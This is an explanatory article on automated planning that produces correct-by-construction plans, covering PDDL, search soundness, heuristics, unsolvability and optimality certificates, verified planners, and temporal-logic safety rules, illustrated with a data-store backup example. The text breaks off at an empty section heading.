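# Planning systems that produce correct-by-construction solutions, and their use in safe AI

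## What does it mean for a plan to be correct by construction?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that computes courses of action, typically for robots, unmanned vehicles and software agents. A planner is a program that takes a formal model of what the available actions do, a starting situation and a goal, and outputs a plan, which is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal from that situation. Many planners are guaranteed to output only plans that meet the stated conditions. Such plans are usually called "correct by construction" because the method that builds them cannot produce a plan that violates the conditions.

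The guarantee is always relative to a model, which describes how the world behaves, and a specification, which formally states all the conditions a solution must meet. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) surveys mathematical methods for designing and checking machines such as self-driving cars. It explains that a proof covers the model and not the actual system, and that correctness has no meaning apart from the specified properties. If the model leaves out a way for an action to fail, or the specification leaves out something people care about, a correct plan can still do damage.

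### States, actions and plans

The simplest setting is classical planning. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) defines it as finding a sequence of actions that turns a given initial state into one satisfying a goal condition, in an environment that is discrete, deterministic and fully observable. This means that the world changes in separate steps, every action has exactly one outcome, and the planner has complete information about the current state.

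A state is a snapshot of the world: the set of facts that are true at one moment. Any fact outside the set is false. An action has preconditions, which determine when an agent may take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) puts this compactly. A planning task is a tuple ⟨F, A, I, G⟩, where F is the set of facts that can be true or false, A the set of actions, I the initial state and G the set of facts that make up the goal. F and A form the domain model. An action *a* is applicable in a state *s* if all its positive preconditions are in *s* and none of its negative preconditions are. Taking it produces the new state

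γ(s, a) = (s \ DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a)

Applying an action removes the facts that it makes false, then adds the facts that it makes true. All other facts stay the same.

A plan is valid if every action is applicable when its turn comes and the final state contains all of G. Following the plan through the model gives a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, which *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026), a paper on robot planning, calls a "trace". The goal constrains only the final state of the trace. A specification can also constrain the earlier states, with a condition such as "never delete anything without a backup".

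### The data store

Suppose an agent manages a data store, and its owner wants the data in a new location and the old copy gone. Four statements describe the situation: a backup exists (B), the backup has passed verification (V), the data is in its new location (M), and the agent has deleted the old copy (D). All four are false at the start. The agent has four actions.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
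|---|---|---|
| Back-up | not D | B becomes true |
| Verify | B | V becomes true |
| Move | not D | M becomes true |
| Delete | not D | D becomes true |

The goal is M and D. Four facts allow sixteen combinations, and the agent can reach twelve of them. The other four would require a backup to be verified without existing.

The shortest plan is "move, delete". D is false at the start, so Move is applicable and leads to the state {M}. D is still false there, so Delete is applicable and leads to {M, D}, which contains the goal. The reverse order fails because Move needs the old copy. The plan is therefore valid by the definition above, but it deletes the old copy when no backup exists. If the move had silently corrupted the data, the owner would have no intact copy. The planner made no error, since the task contains no condition about backups.

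Now add the rule "delete only if V". The easiest way to do this is to make V a second precondition of Delete, and "move, delete" then breaks down at its second step. Delete needs V, which only Verify makes true. Verify needs B, which only Back-up makes true. The goal also needs Move, so every plan now has at least four actions. Back-up has to precede Verify and Verify has to precede Delete, while Move can go anywhere before Delete. That leaves three shortest plans:

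- back-up, verify, move, delete
- back-up, move, verify, delete
- move, back-up, verify, delete

The rule reduces the number of reachable states that satisfy the goal from three to one, the state in which all four facts are true. An agent can still follow the rule and make the goal unreachable if it backs up, verifies and then deletes before moving, because there is then no old copy left to move.

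### Testing, checking and constructing

People most often gain trust in a solution by testing it. An engineer could run "move, delete" on a spare data store a hundred times, and it would pass every time the move went well. Tests give evidence about the runs that somebody tried, and in a complicated system those runs may not include the dangerous combination of conditions. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe an autonomous car with three components: a planner that draws the path, a safety system that brakes hard when the car strays from the path near an obstacle, and a controller that limits how fast the wheels turn at low speed. When the car merges into traffic through a tight turn facing a concrete barrier, it cannot steer quickly enough and drifts towards the barrier. The safety system brakes, the lower speed tightens the steering limit further, and the car can end up stuttering in the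 middle of an intersection. Simulation and testing easily miss this fault because each component is straightforward in isolation and the fault appears only under a particular set of conditions.

Another way to get a correct plan is to generate a candidate and then check it. The checker starts from the initial state, applies the actions one at a time, and rejects the plan if a precondition fails or the final state doesn't satisfy the goal. For a finite plan in a deterministic model, this takes a single pass. The candidate can come from an unreliable source, even a guess, because only the checker needs to be trusted.

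One can also use a method that cannot output a wrong solution. *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) used logic to distinguish checking, verifying and writing programs, with list sorting as its example. Let R(x, y) be true when y is a sorted version of x. Checking means determining whether R(a, b) holds for two particular lists. Verifying means determining whether R(x, g(x)) holds for every x, where g is a program that a person has already written. Program writing means proving that for every x there is a y with R(x, y), and obtaining the program from the proof. Green remarked that the test is often much easier to write than the program, and that a problem is arguably not well defined until someone has supplied an effective test for its solution.

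The distinction between checking a plan and constructing a correct one is not sharp. An unreliable generator combined with a reliable checker is correct by construction as a whole, provided it releases only the plans the checker accepts. It differs from a constructive method mostly in efficiency, because a constructive method uses the specification to guide its work, while a generator that ignores the specification may never produce an acceptable plan. In either case, the guarantee also assumes that the program implements its method faithfully, which is a separate problem.

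### Where the idea comes from

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked how to derive a circuit automatically from mathematical requirements on its behaviour. His question started the field of reactive synthesis, in which algorithms compute strategies that satisfy a specification whatever the environment does, provided it stays within stated assumptions.

Planning researchers reached the same idea through theorem proving. Green's program QA3, at the Stanford Research Institute, took facts about the world and the effects of actions as axioms. To get a plan, the user asked QA3 to prove that there exists a state in which the goal holds. QA3 had to prove this constructively, by building such a state, and the only way to build one was to apply actions to the starting state, so the proof also produced a plan. In one of Green's examples, an object is at position b, one axiom covers pushing it from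 b to c, and another covers pushing it from c to d. Asked for a state with the object at d, QA3 returned an expression meaning "push from b to c, then from c to d". Green could therefore state that the answers are correct whatever search strategy the prover uses, and that programs written this way "have no errors". In *PROW*, Waldinger and Lee (1969) likewise claimed that the LISP programs their system produced from specifications were free from logical errors and needed no debugging.

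Green treated these as claims about logic, not about the world. His robot pushed objects over an uneven floor without gripping them or knowing how their weight was distributed, so its axioms were approximations at best. He proposed a loop in which the robot would plan, push, back up, look where the object had ended up, and plan again.

Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, kept logic for reasoning within each situation but stopped using it to apply actions. They found it grossly inefficient that Green's system mixed this reasoning with the search through possible situations. They also objected that it needed an axiom for everything an action leaves unchanged, such as the positions of boxes when the robot moves, a difficulty known as the frame problem. STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver) gave each action a precondition, a list of statements to add and a list to delete, and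 assumed that every other statement stayed true. The formula for γ above is a simplified form of that convention. The assumption saves a great deal of work, but it can fail. Green had already noticed that an object being pushed may knock into another one, and an action description that omits this is wrong.

Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, gave researchers the common notation they still needed, the Planning Domain Definition Language, for a planning competition held that year. It describes what they called the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what they do, and deliberately contains no advice on how to search. The domain model and the particular problem are defined separately, so one model can serve many problems. A solution, or valid plan as the term is used here, is a series of actions that is feasible from the initial situation and makes the goal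 true at the end. A smaller line of work kept the link with program synthesis. *How To Clear A Block*, for example, treats planning as automated deduction and uses methods adapted from program synthesis to derive plans with branches and recursion.

### Soundness and completeness

A planner is sound if it never outputs a plan that violates the specification in the given model. It is complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "no plan" to every task is sound. Neither property concerns the length of the plan. For the first version of the data store, a planner that returns "back-up, verify, move, delete" is sound even though half of its steps are unnecessary. Planners that guarantee a least-cost plan are also called "optimal".

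Completeness matters most when no plan exists. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026), which is about finding and repairing flaws in planning tasks, defines a task as unsolvable if no sequence of actions reaches the goal. This can happen because the rules in the specification conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite official driving guidance in Singapore that advises leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle and forbids crossing a solid double white line. A car cannot follow both rules and get past a badly parked vehicle in a narrow lane.

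Sometimes a designer wants a task to be unsolvable. In the data store example, a designer can give a planner the goal "D and not V", which means the original is deleted and there is no verified backup. In the first version of the example, the single action Delete achieves this goal. Once V is a precondition of Delete, no plan exists, because no action makes V false again. A planner that proves this has shown that no sequence of the agent's actions can break the rule in the model, which is much stronger than showing that one particular plan keeps it. But failing to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists. Green listed "no proof found" as a separate outcome, which occurs when the search reaches a limit on time or memory and supports no conclusion about the task.

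### Safety and liveness

Conditions on behaviour come in two basic kinds. A safety rule, such as "delete only if V", requires that something bad never happens. A liveness rule requires that something good eventually happens, such as the data reaching its new location. A run breaks a safety rule at a definite moment and cannot undo the breach later, but it can still fulfil a liveness rule for as long as it continues. Since a plan ends, its goal takes the place of a liveness rule, and the last state determines whether the plan has met it.

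The 1998 version of PDDL included "safety constraints", with an example similar to the data store: a software agent must not delete files that are not backed up on tape. But Ghallab and colleagues required only that the constraint hold at the end of the plan. In the first version of the data store, the plan "back-up, move, delete, verify" therefore satisfies the constraint "not D, or V" under the 1998 definition. The third action violates the constraint by deleting the original before anyone has verified the backup, but the fourth makes V true, so the constraint holds again at the end. This is harmless in the model, where Verify always succeeds, but verification is worth doing in a real data store because it sometimes fails. According to *PDDL papers*, a list kept by the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling, the language subset for the 2000 competition dropped these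 constraints along with other features that competitors had not used. PDDL 3.0, for the 2006 competition, introduced constraints on the whole trace, which modellers write in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events.

In the data store, doing nothing satisfies every safety rule. The empty plan's trace is a single state in which D is false, so no deletion has occurred and no rule about deletion can fail. But the data also never moves. Prohibitions alone, however many, cannot make an agent useful, because an agent that breaks none of them may be idle. Similarly, a planner that never returns a plan is sound, because soundness is a safety property of a planner, while completeness is closer to a liveness property.

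Inaction is safe in the example only because the initial state breaks no rule and nothing changes unless the agent acts. In *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) warned that society will reject autonomous agents without some credible means of making them safe. They started from Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A robot that stands still injures no one but may well break the law by letting someone come to harm. The equivalent for the data store would be a disk that fails before the agent has made a backup, an event that none of the model's four actions describes.

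## How does a planner find a valid plan, and why can its answer be trusted?

Most classical planners find plans by searching. They start from the initial state, work out which states the applicable actions lead to, and continue from those states until they reach one that satisfies the goal. It is easy to prove that this procedure returns only valid plans. The hard parts are finding a plan before time or memory runs out, and making sure that the planner, usually a large and heavily optimised program, carries out the procedure correctly.

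### Forward search

A forward search keeps a queue of states that it has found but not yet examined. It also records the actions that led to each state it has found. At each step it removes one state from the queue and expands it, which means checking which actions are applicable and computing the state that each one produces. It adds new states to the queue and ignores any it has found before. Breadth-first search, the simplest version, always takes the state that has waited longest, so it finds states in order of their distance from the start.

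In the data store without the rule about deletion, the search begins in the state where all four facts are false, written {}. Back-up, Move and Delete are applicable there and lead to {B}, {M} and {D}. Verify is not applicable because there is no backup yet. The search then expands {B}. Back-up leads to {B} again, so the search ignores the result, and the other three actions lead to {B, V}, {B, M} and {B, D}. Next it expands {M}. Back-up and Move lead to states that it has already found, but Delete leads to {M, D}. That state contains the goal, so the search stops and returns "move, delete". It has expanded three states and found eight of the twelve reachable ones. If it had gone on, it would have found all twelve:

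| Actions from the start | Old copy still there | Moved and deleted (goal) | Deleted but never moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {} | | |
| 1 | {B}, {M} | | {D} |
| 2 | {B, V}, {B, M} | {M, D} | {B, D} |
| 3 | {B, V, M} | {B, M, D} | {B, V, D} |
| 4 | | {B, V, M, D} | |

The three states in the last column are dead ends, because no sequence of actions leads from them to the goal. No action is applicable in {D}. In {B, D} and {B, V, D}, the agent can still verify the backup, but it can no longer move anything. Dead ends do no harm during a search, because the planner takes another state from the queue. An agent that tried out actions on the real data store would have lost the data.

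With the rule "delete only if V", only eight states are reachable, and the only dead end left is {B, V, D}. The search finds the goal last, after four actions.

### Why the result is valid

The proof that forward search is sound uses induction on the length of the recorded action sequences. It shows that, for every state *s* the search has found, the recorded sequence is applicable from the initial state *I* and ends in *s*.

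- **Length 0.** Only *I* has an empty record, and doing nothing in *I* leaves the world in *I*.
- **Length n + 1.** Suppose the claim holds for records of length *n*, and let *s′* be a state whose record has *n* + 1 actions. The search made this record by adding an action *a* to the record of some state *s*, after checking that *a* is applicable in *s* and computing *s′* = γ(*s*, *a*). By assumption the record of *s* leads from *I* to *s*, so the longer record leads from *I* to *s′*.

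The search returns a record only if the record's last state contains every goal fact, so any plan it returns is valid. As with Green's theorem prover, correctness doesn't depend on the search order.

The search is also complete, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists. Suppose a plan exists, but the search ends without finding a goal state. The plan's trace starts in a state the search found and ends in one it missed, so somewhere along the trace a found state is followed directly by a missed one. This is a contradiction, because the search would have expanded the found state before ending, and that would have produced the missed one. The search always ends, because there are finitely many states and each enters the queue at most once. So if the queue empties before the search finds a goal state, no plan exists.

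Real planners can fail to meet these conditions. A planner that keeps no record of the states it has found can apply Back-up in {B} forever. One that searches no deeper than three actions misses every plan that follows the deletion rule. Tasks with numbers that can grow without limit have infinitely many states, and *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) points out that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a task has a plan.

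### Heuristics

Four facts allow 16 states, but a hundred facts allow about 10³⁰, so a planner can't try them all. It needs a heuristic, which estimates how far a given state is from the goal. Planners often get this estimate by solving an easier version of the task, commonly one that ignores delete effects.

We can see this in the data store by replacing the precondition "not D" with a fact O, "the old copy exists", which is true at the start. Delete then makes D true and O false. The easier version, called the relaxed task, leaves out the effect that makes O false, so O stays true after a deletion. Both "delete, move" and "move, delete" now work, and the estimate from the initial state is two actions, which happens to be correct. In {D}, O is already false and no action makes it true, so Move is impossible even in the relaxed task. The estimate is therefore infinite, and the planner can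 discard {D} without expanding it. The same happens in the other two dead ends.

The relaxed task is easier because no action can undo the work of another. Every plan for the real task also works in the relaxed one, since ignoring deletions never makes a precondition false. The minimum cost of a relaxed plan is therefore never higher than the minimum cost of a real plan. A heuristic that uses the relaxed minimum as its estimate is called "admissible" because it never overestimates the real cost.

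Finding the lowest-cost relaxed plan can still be slow. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) describes a heuristic called h^max that simplifies further by counting the cost of making several facts true as the cost of the highest-cost one. With the deletion rule in place, B and M each cost one action from the start, V costs two because it needs B, and D costs three because it needs V. The goal is M and D, so the estimate is three, but the real cost is four.

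A* search uses these estimates to find optimal plans. It always expands the state for which the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost is lowest. When it takes a goal state from the queue, every other state in the queue has an equal or higher total. If the heuristic is admissible, no plan through those states can be cheaper. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, prove admissibility from two conditions that are easier to check, where c(a) is the cost of an action:

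h(s) = 0 for every goal state s

h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′) whenever action a leads from s to s′

Along any plan, the estimate falls by at most the cost of each action and ends at zero, so at the start it can't exceed the cost of the whole plan. An example comes from Miconic, a benchmark in which a lift carries passengers to their floors. The heuristic counts two actions for each waiting passenger (boarding and leaving), one for each passenger aboard (leaving), and one for each floor, other than the current one, that the lift must still visit. No action can reduce this total by more than one.

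A bad heuristic can't make the search return an invalid plan, because the soundness proof doesn't depend on the order of the queue. If the heuristic overestimates, A* may return a suboptimal plan. The worst mistake is an infinite estimate for a state from which the goal is reachable, because the planner then discards that state and may miss the only plan. Otherwise, a bad heuristic only slows the search, though sometimes by a lot. Pereira and colleagues ran several planners on 900 tasks from a 2023 competition, with five minutes of processor time for each task. The planner Scorpion solved 157 without guidance and 221 with its recommended heuristics. Their own planner, LeanPlan, solved 281. Its biggest gain was in a domain where a worker walks down a one-way path, picks up spanners and tightens nuts at the end. A worker who walks past too many spanners can never finish, and LeanPlan's heuristic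 detects these dead ends. LeanPlan solved 72 of the 90 tasks in that domain, while Scorpion solved 30 with or without its heuristics.

### Planning as satisfiability

A planner can also hand the problem to a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that takes a logical formula and looks for an assignment of true and false that satisfies it. Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed this in 1992. The planner picks a number of time steps, called the horizon, and writes a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some plan fits within it. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, describe a version with one variable for each fact at each time point and one for each action at each step. The formula requires the following:

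- The facts have their initial values at time 0, and the goal facts are true at the horizon.
- If an action happens at time t, its preconditions are true at t and its effects hold at t + 1.
- If a fact changes between t and t + 1, an action with that effect happened at t.
- Two actions can't happen at the same time if one deletes a fact that the other needs.

The third requirement deals with the frame problem.

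Suppose the horizon is one in the first version of the data store. M and D are false at time 0 and must be true at time 1, so Move and Delete must both happen at time 0. But Delete removes O, which Move needs, so the formula is unsatisfiable. With a horizon of two, the solver can put Move at time 0 and Delete at time 1, and the planner reads the plan from the solver's assignment. The deletion rule raises the necessary horizon only to three, even though the shortest plan then has four actions, because Back-up and Move don't interfere and can share a time step. The planner can put actions from the same step in either order.

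An assignment that satisfies the formula always gives a valid plan. An unsatisfiable formula rules out only the plans that fit within the horizon, so the planner tries again with a longer horizon. To prove that no plan exists, it needs an upper limit on the length of a shortest plan. A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so with *n* facts it has at most 2ⁿ − 1 actions. This limit is 15 for the data store but too large to be useful for most tasks, so researchers have developed algorithms that compute tighter limits.

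### How hard is planning?

Deciding whether a classical planning task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, no matter how long it takes. Planning is in this class because an algorithm can save memory by taking far more time. To find out whether one state can lead to another within 2ᵏ actions, the algorithm tries every possible state as a halfway point and checks each half the same way, with a limit of 2ᵏ⁻¹ actions. These checks nest only *k* deep, so the algorithm never has to store many states at once. "Complete" means that planning is also at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

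No known algorithm is fast on every planning task, and most researchers believe none can exist. Even writing down the plan can take too long. For example, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks is easy to describe in PDDL, but its shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

This describes the worst case, and planners do well on many large tasks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested three leading classical planners on 360 difficult tasks, with half an hour and 8 GiB of memory for each. The planners solved 204, 227 and 234 of them, and the best language model solved 245. Some tasks involved stacking as many as 477 blocks, with plans of more than a thousand steps. The results depended heavily on the domain. All three planners solved all 45 lift tasks, but they solved only 10, 10 and 21 of the 45 tasks in which robots paint floor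 tiles. A planner that runs out of time has not shown whether a plan exists, so a system that relies on one needs a safe way to behave when no plan arrives.

### What if the planner has a bug?

The soundness proof covers an algorithm, but a real planner also includes thousands of lines of code to read PDDL files, fill in action templates with particular objects, and save time and memory. Abdulaziz and Kurz found mistakes in Madagascar, a well-established SAT-based planner, by comparing it with an encoder they had proved correct. In at least 24 cases, Madagascar produced an unsatisfiable formula for a task that had a plan within the horizon, so a user would wrongly conclude that no such plan existed.

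The opposite mistake, returning an invalid plan, is much easier to catch, because a program called a validator can check the finished plan. Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox developed VAL, the most widely used validator, which works with any planner. Pereira and colleagues and Corrêa and colleagues both ran it on every plan in their experiments. A bug in the planner can still prevent the user from getting a plan, but VAL will reject any invalid plan the planner returns.

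Users still have to trust VAL, which could have bugs or reflect its programmers' misunderstanding of part of PDDL. Mohammad Abdulaziz and Peter Lammich therefore built a validator in 2018 and proved it correct with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. Proof assistants help people write mathematical proofs and check every step with a small program called the kernel. Such a proof is only as good as its definition of a valid plan, so they also proved basic facts about their definitions, such as that executing a well-formed action in a valid state always produces another valid state. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) did the same for plans whose actions take time and can overlap. People who use a verified validator still rely on the definitions, the kernel, the unverified code that reads the input files, and the compiler that turns the program into machine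 code. These are far smaller or more widely tested than a planner.

### Why "no plan exists" needs a certificate

A claim that no plan exists covers every possible sequence of actions, so a validator can't check it by executing a plan. The planner could list all the reachable states, but the list would be far too long for a large task. A certificate can instead describe a condition that is true at the start, stays true whatever the agent does, and is false in every goal state.

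Take again the goal "D and not V", which the deletion rule puts out of reach. The condition "D is false or V is true" proves this:

- It is true initially, because D is false.
- No action can make it false. Only Delete makes D true, Delete needs V, and no action makes V false.
- It is false in every state that satisfies the goal.

A checker has to look at the initial state, the goal and the four actions, but it doesn't have to search. The condition is true in twelve of the sixteen states, including four the agent can't reach, which is fine as long as none of those four satisfies the goal. Allowing extra states keeps certificates short. If the store also contained a thousand unrelated files, the number of reachable states could be enormous, but the same condition would work.

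Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert introduced certificates of unsolvability for classical planning in 2017, with programs to check them, and proposed a second form in 2018. According to Dold and colleagues, the two forms cover very diverse planning algorithms. The user has to trust the checker but not the planner, so a checker could have detected Madagascar's false claims. However, short certificates don't always exist. If they did, NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, would equal PSPACE, and most computer scientists think NP is smaller. Wang and Abdulaziz write that even in practice certificates become exponentially long unless their format is very carefully designed, and that the format of Eriksson and colleagues keeps them short for large classes of tasks.

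### Certificates of optimality

A plan is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower cost. The same kind of argument can prove this if the condition includes the cost so far. In the data store with the deletion rule and the original goal, let *c* be the number of actions taken. The condition is that V is true only if B is, D is true only if V is, and at most *c* of the four facts B, V, M and D are true. It holds at the start, when *c* is zero and all four facts are false. Each action adds one to *c* and makes at most one more fact true, and the preconditions of Verify and Delete preserve the rest of the condition. If M and D are both true, as the goal requires, then V and B must be true as well, so *c* is at least four. Every valid plan therefore has at least four actions, and a validator can confirm that "back-up, verify, move, delete" has exactly four.

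In 2023, Esther Mugdan, Remo Christen and Eriksson published the first work on optimality certificates for planning. It included two methods, which Dold and colleagues later assessed. The first turns the claim that a plan is optimal into a claim that a new task is unsolvable, but this task can be exponentially larger than the original. The second extends an earlier proof system for unsolvability and avoids this growth, but it suits only some kinds of heuristic.

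Dold and colleagues write the condition as a set of linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, which makes it easy to reason about costs. They modify A* to record, as it searches, the cost at which it expanded each state and the heuristic's justification that the remaining states can't lead to a lower-cost plan. VAL confirms the plan and its cost, and then a separate verifier uses VeriPB, an existing proof checker, to show that no plan costs less. Users therefore have to trust VAL, the verifier, and VeriPB, but not A* or the heuristic. Dold and colleagues argue that keeping the record slows A* by at most a constant factor, provided that the heuristic's part of the record also slows the heuristic by at most a constant factor. Pattern databases, which look up precomputed costs from a version of the task that keeps only some of the facts, meet this condition. The slowdown may be greater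 for h^max, because at each state it evaluates, some actions need an amount of work that grows with the number of facts. Even a constant factor can be large, and the argument is a mathematical one, not a measurement of running times. They conjecture that the method extends to most other optimal planners.

### Verified planners

The remaining option is to prove the planner correct. Abdulaziz and Kurz did this for the two parts of a SAT-based planner that translate between planning and logic. They proved in Isabelle/HOL that the formula is satisfiable if a plan fits within the horizon, and that every plan the program reads off an assignment is valid. The program has about 1,200 lines of code and the proof about 17,500. Users don't have to trust the SAT solver when the planner finds a plan, because the verified code checks the solver's assignment against the formula. To trust a claim that no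 plan fits, they also need a verified solver or a checkable proof from the solver, both of which exist. The proof doesn't cover the translator from another planner, Fast Downward, which first reads the PDDL and fills in the action templates, so a mistake there would go unnoticed.

The verified encoder was about ten times slower than Madagascar and often ran out of memory, because it built the whole formula before writing any of it out. In the logistics domain, for example, the solver Kissat found assignments for 358 of the verified encoder's formulas and 986 of Madagascar's. In a transport domain, the counts were 2 and 78. When the verified encoder did produce a formula, Kissat solved it faster than Madagascar's, so the problem was mostly memory use, which the authors expected to be able to fix.

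Wang and Abdulaziz combined a verified program with certificates to show when temporal tasks have no plan. In one of their benchmarks, someone has to mend fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches that burn out, which is impossible if there are more than twice as many fuses as matches. Their system translates the task into a network of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. An ordinary model checker, a program that explores the states of such machines, then looks for a way to reach the goal and outputs a certificate if there is none. They verified the translation, and the certificate checker had already been verified, so they don't have to trust the model checker. The translation never excludes a valid plan, so the system can't falsely prove that a task is unsolvable. It can fail to prove that an unsolvable task is unsolvable, because the translation sometimes allows behaviour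 that isn't possible in the original task.

The verified system proved 75 of 397 benchmark tasks unsolvable, with a limit of 30 minutes and 48 GiB per task. Among the unverified alternatives, the model checker nuXmv proved 146 unsolvable, the planner OPTIC 106, and the model checker UPPAAL 66. Of the verified system's 75 proofs, 68 came from a single domain, in which robots with limited batteries carry pallets. The user still has to trust the program that fills in the action templates, the PDDL parser, Isabelle's kernel and code generator, and the compiler.

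LeanPlan comes closest to a verified planner that can compete with ordinary ones. Pereira and colleagues wrote it in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and proved that its A* search returns only valid plans. If the heuristic meets the two conditions above, the plans are also optimal. A language model wrote the heuristics and the proofs that they meet those conditions, and Lean's kernel checked the proofs. To measure how much verification alone affects performance, the team ran LeanPlan and Scorpion without heuristics on 1,170 tasks. LeanPlan solved 162 and Scorpion 166. On the competition tasks that both solved, LeanPlan's search took about 1.5 times as long, a much smaller penalty than in Abdulaziz and Kurz's work. With heuristics, LeanPlan solved 348 tasks and Scorpion 272. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026)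 also uses Lean, to check programs that solve every task in a domain.

LeanPlan's guarantee covers only tasks in which all actions have the same cost, and each heuristic relies on assumptions about the domain that the planner checks before it starts. Three of the 1,170 tasks failed such a check, and LeanPlan rejected them. Users also have to trust Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime, the PDDL parser, and the definitions of what PDDL means. The proofs don't cover the answer "no plan". LeanPlan represents an infinite estimate by a very large number and discards any state whose estimate reaches it, so in principle it could discard a state from which a plan with an extremely high cost exists. To be sure that an agent can never delete unverified data, a user would still need a certificate of unsolvability.

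## How are safety conditions stated and built into the search?

The owner of the data store can enforce "delete only if V" with an extra precondition on Delete, because the current state shows whether anyone has verified the backup. Other safety rules depend on what happened earlier in the plan or what must still happen later. People usually write these rules as temporal logic formulas. The planner can convert each formula into a small automaton that tracks whether the plan has followed the rule so far, then search the planning task and the automata together.

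### Rules about the order of events

In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) as a language for specifying concurrent programs. Such programs may run forever, so LTL formulas describe infinite runs. Plans end, so planning researchers often use LTLf, which has the same syntax but describes finite traces. In 2013, De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out what its operators mean at position i of a trace s₀, …, sₙ:

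- **Next.** ○φ is true if i < n and φ is true at position i + 1.
- **Until.** φ U ψ is true if ψ is true at some position j, with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j.
- **Eventually.** ◇φ is true if φ is true now or at some later position. It is short for "true U φ".
- **Always.** □φ is true if φ is true now and at every later position up to n. It is short for ¬◇¬φ.

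A plan keeps a rule if the formula is true at position 0 of the plan's trace. Here are five typical rules for the data store:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| The old copy is never gone while the backup is unverified | □(D → V) |
| Someone verifies the backup at some point | ◇V |
| Nobody moves the data until a backup exists | (¬M) U B |
| Whenever a backup exists, its verification is done or still to come | □(B → ◇V) |
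| Verification comes directly after backing up | □((B ∧ ¬V) → ○V) |

The deletion rule left three shortest plans. "Move, back-up, verify, delete" breaks the until rule, because M becomes true before B. "Back-up, move, verify, delete" breaks the last rule, because the agent moves the data between backing up and verifying. Only "back-up, verify, move, delete" satisfies all five rules.

Some formulas change meaning when runs are finite. For example, □(D → ○D), where D means that a copy is deleted, says on an infinite run that a deleted copy stays deleted. On a finite run, no plan that deletes the copy can satisfy it, because D would have to be true in the last state, where every formula that begins with ○ is false because there is no next state. If the task requires the deletion, the planner will correctly report that there is no solution. The "weak next" operator avoids this problem because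 it is true in the last state whatever formula follows it. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that □◇φ also changes meaning. On an infinite run, it means that φ keeps recurring, which suits a robot that must patrol a room forever. On a finite run, both □◇φ and ◇□φ mean only that φ is true in the last state.

LTLf cannot express some rules. For example, it cannot express that a log must be up to date at every second step, because that requires counting in twos. De Giacomo and Vardi therefore combined it with regular expressions in a richer logic called LDLf, and proved that deciding whether a formula can be satisfied is PSPACE-complete in both logics. LTLf also describes only a single run, so no operator in the list directly expresses a rule about runs that could happen, such as "the owner must always be able to get the old copy back".

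### Turning a formula into an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a table that gives the next state for each state and input. Some states are accepting, and the DFA accepts a sequence of inputs if it ends in one of them. For a safety rule, the inputs are the world states of the plan's trace, in order.

One way to build the automaton is to work out what remains of the formula after each input. For (¬M) U B, if B is true in the current world state, the plan has kept the rule and nothing remains. If B is false and M is true, the plan has broken the rule. If both are false, the same formula must hold from the next world state onwards. This gives an automaton with three states, "waiting", "kept" and "broken". Only "kept" is accepting, because a trace that ends in "waiting" contains no backup. The formula □(B → ◇V) needs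 only two states, one where no backup is awaiting verification and one where a backup is. A plan may pass through the second state but must not end there.

Every LTLf formula has such an automaton, but it can be large. The usual method first builds a nondeterministic automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the formula, and then makes it deterministic, which can cause a second exponential increase. According to *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026), this doubly exponential growth is rare in practice.

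The planner then searches the product of the domain and the automaton. Each node is a pair (s, q), where s is a world state and q is an automaton state. An action *a* leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′), where s′ = γ(s, a) as before and q′ is the automaton's next state after it reads s′. The search stops when it reaches a pair (s, q) where s contains the goal and q is accepting. It can immediately discard any pair whose automaton state means the plan can no longer satisfy the rule.

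The earlier proofs of soundness and completeness still hold, since the product is a larger but still finite set of states. The drawback is its size, which is multiplied by the number of automaton states for each rule. With several rules, each pair becomes a longer tuple with one automaton state per rule. Ten rules with three automaton states each could make the search space 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as large, though the planner can usually reach only a small part of it.

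A planning domain is itself a kind of automaton, so the same tools can process both halves of the product. In *PDDL to DFA*, De Giacomo, Di Stasio and Parretti convert a PDDL domain directly into an automaton whose size is at worst singly exponential in the number of facts. They avoid writing the domain as an LTLf formula first because that risks doubly exponential growth.

### Notifying the owner

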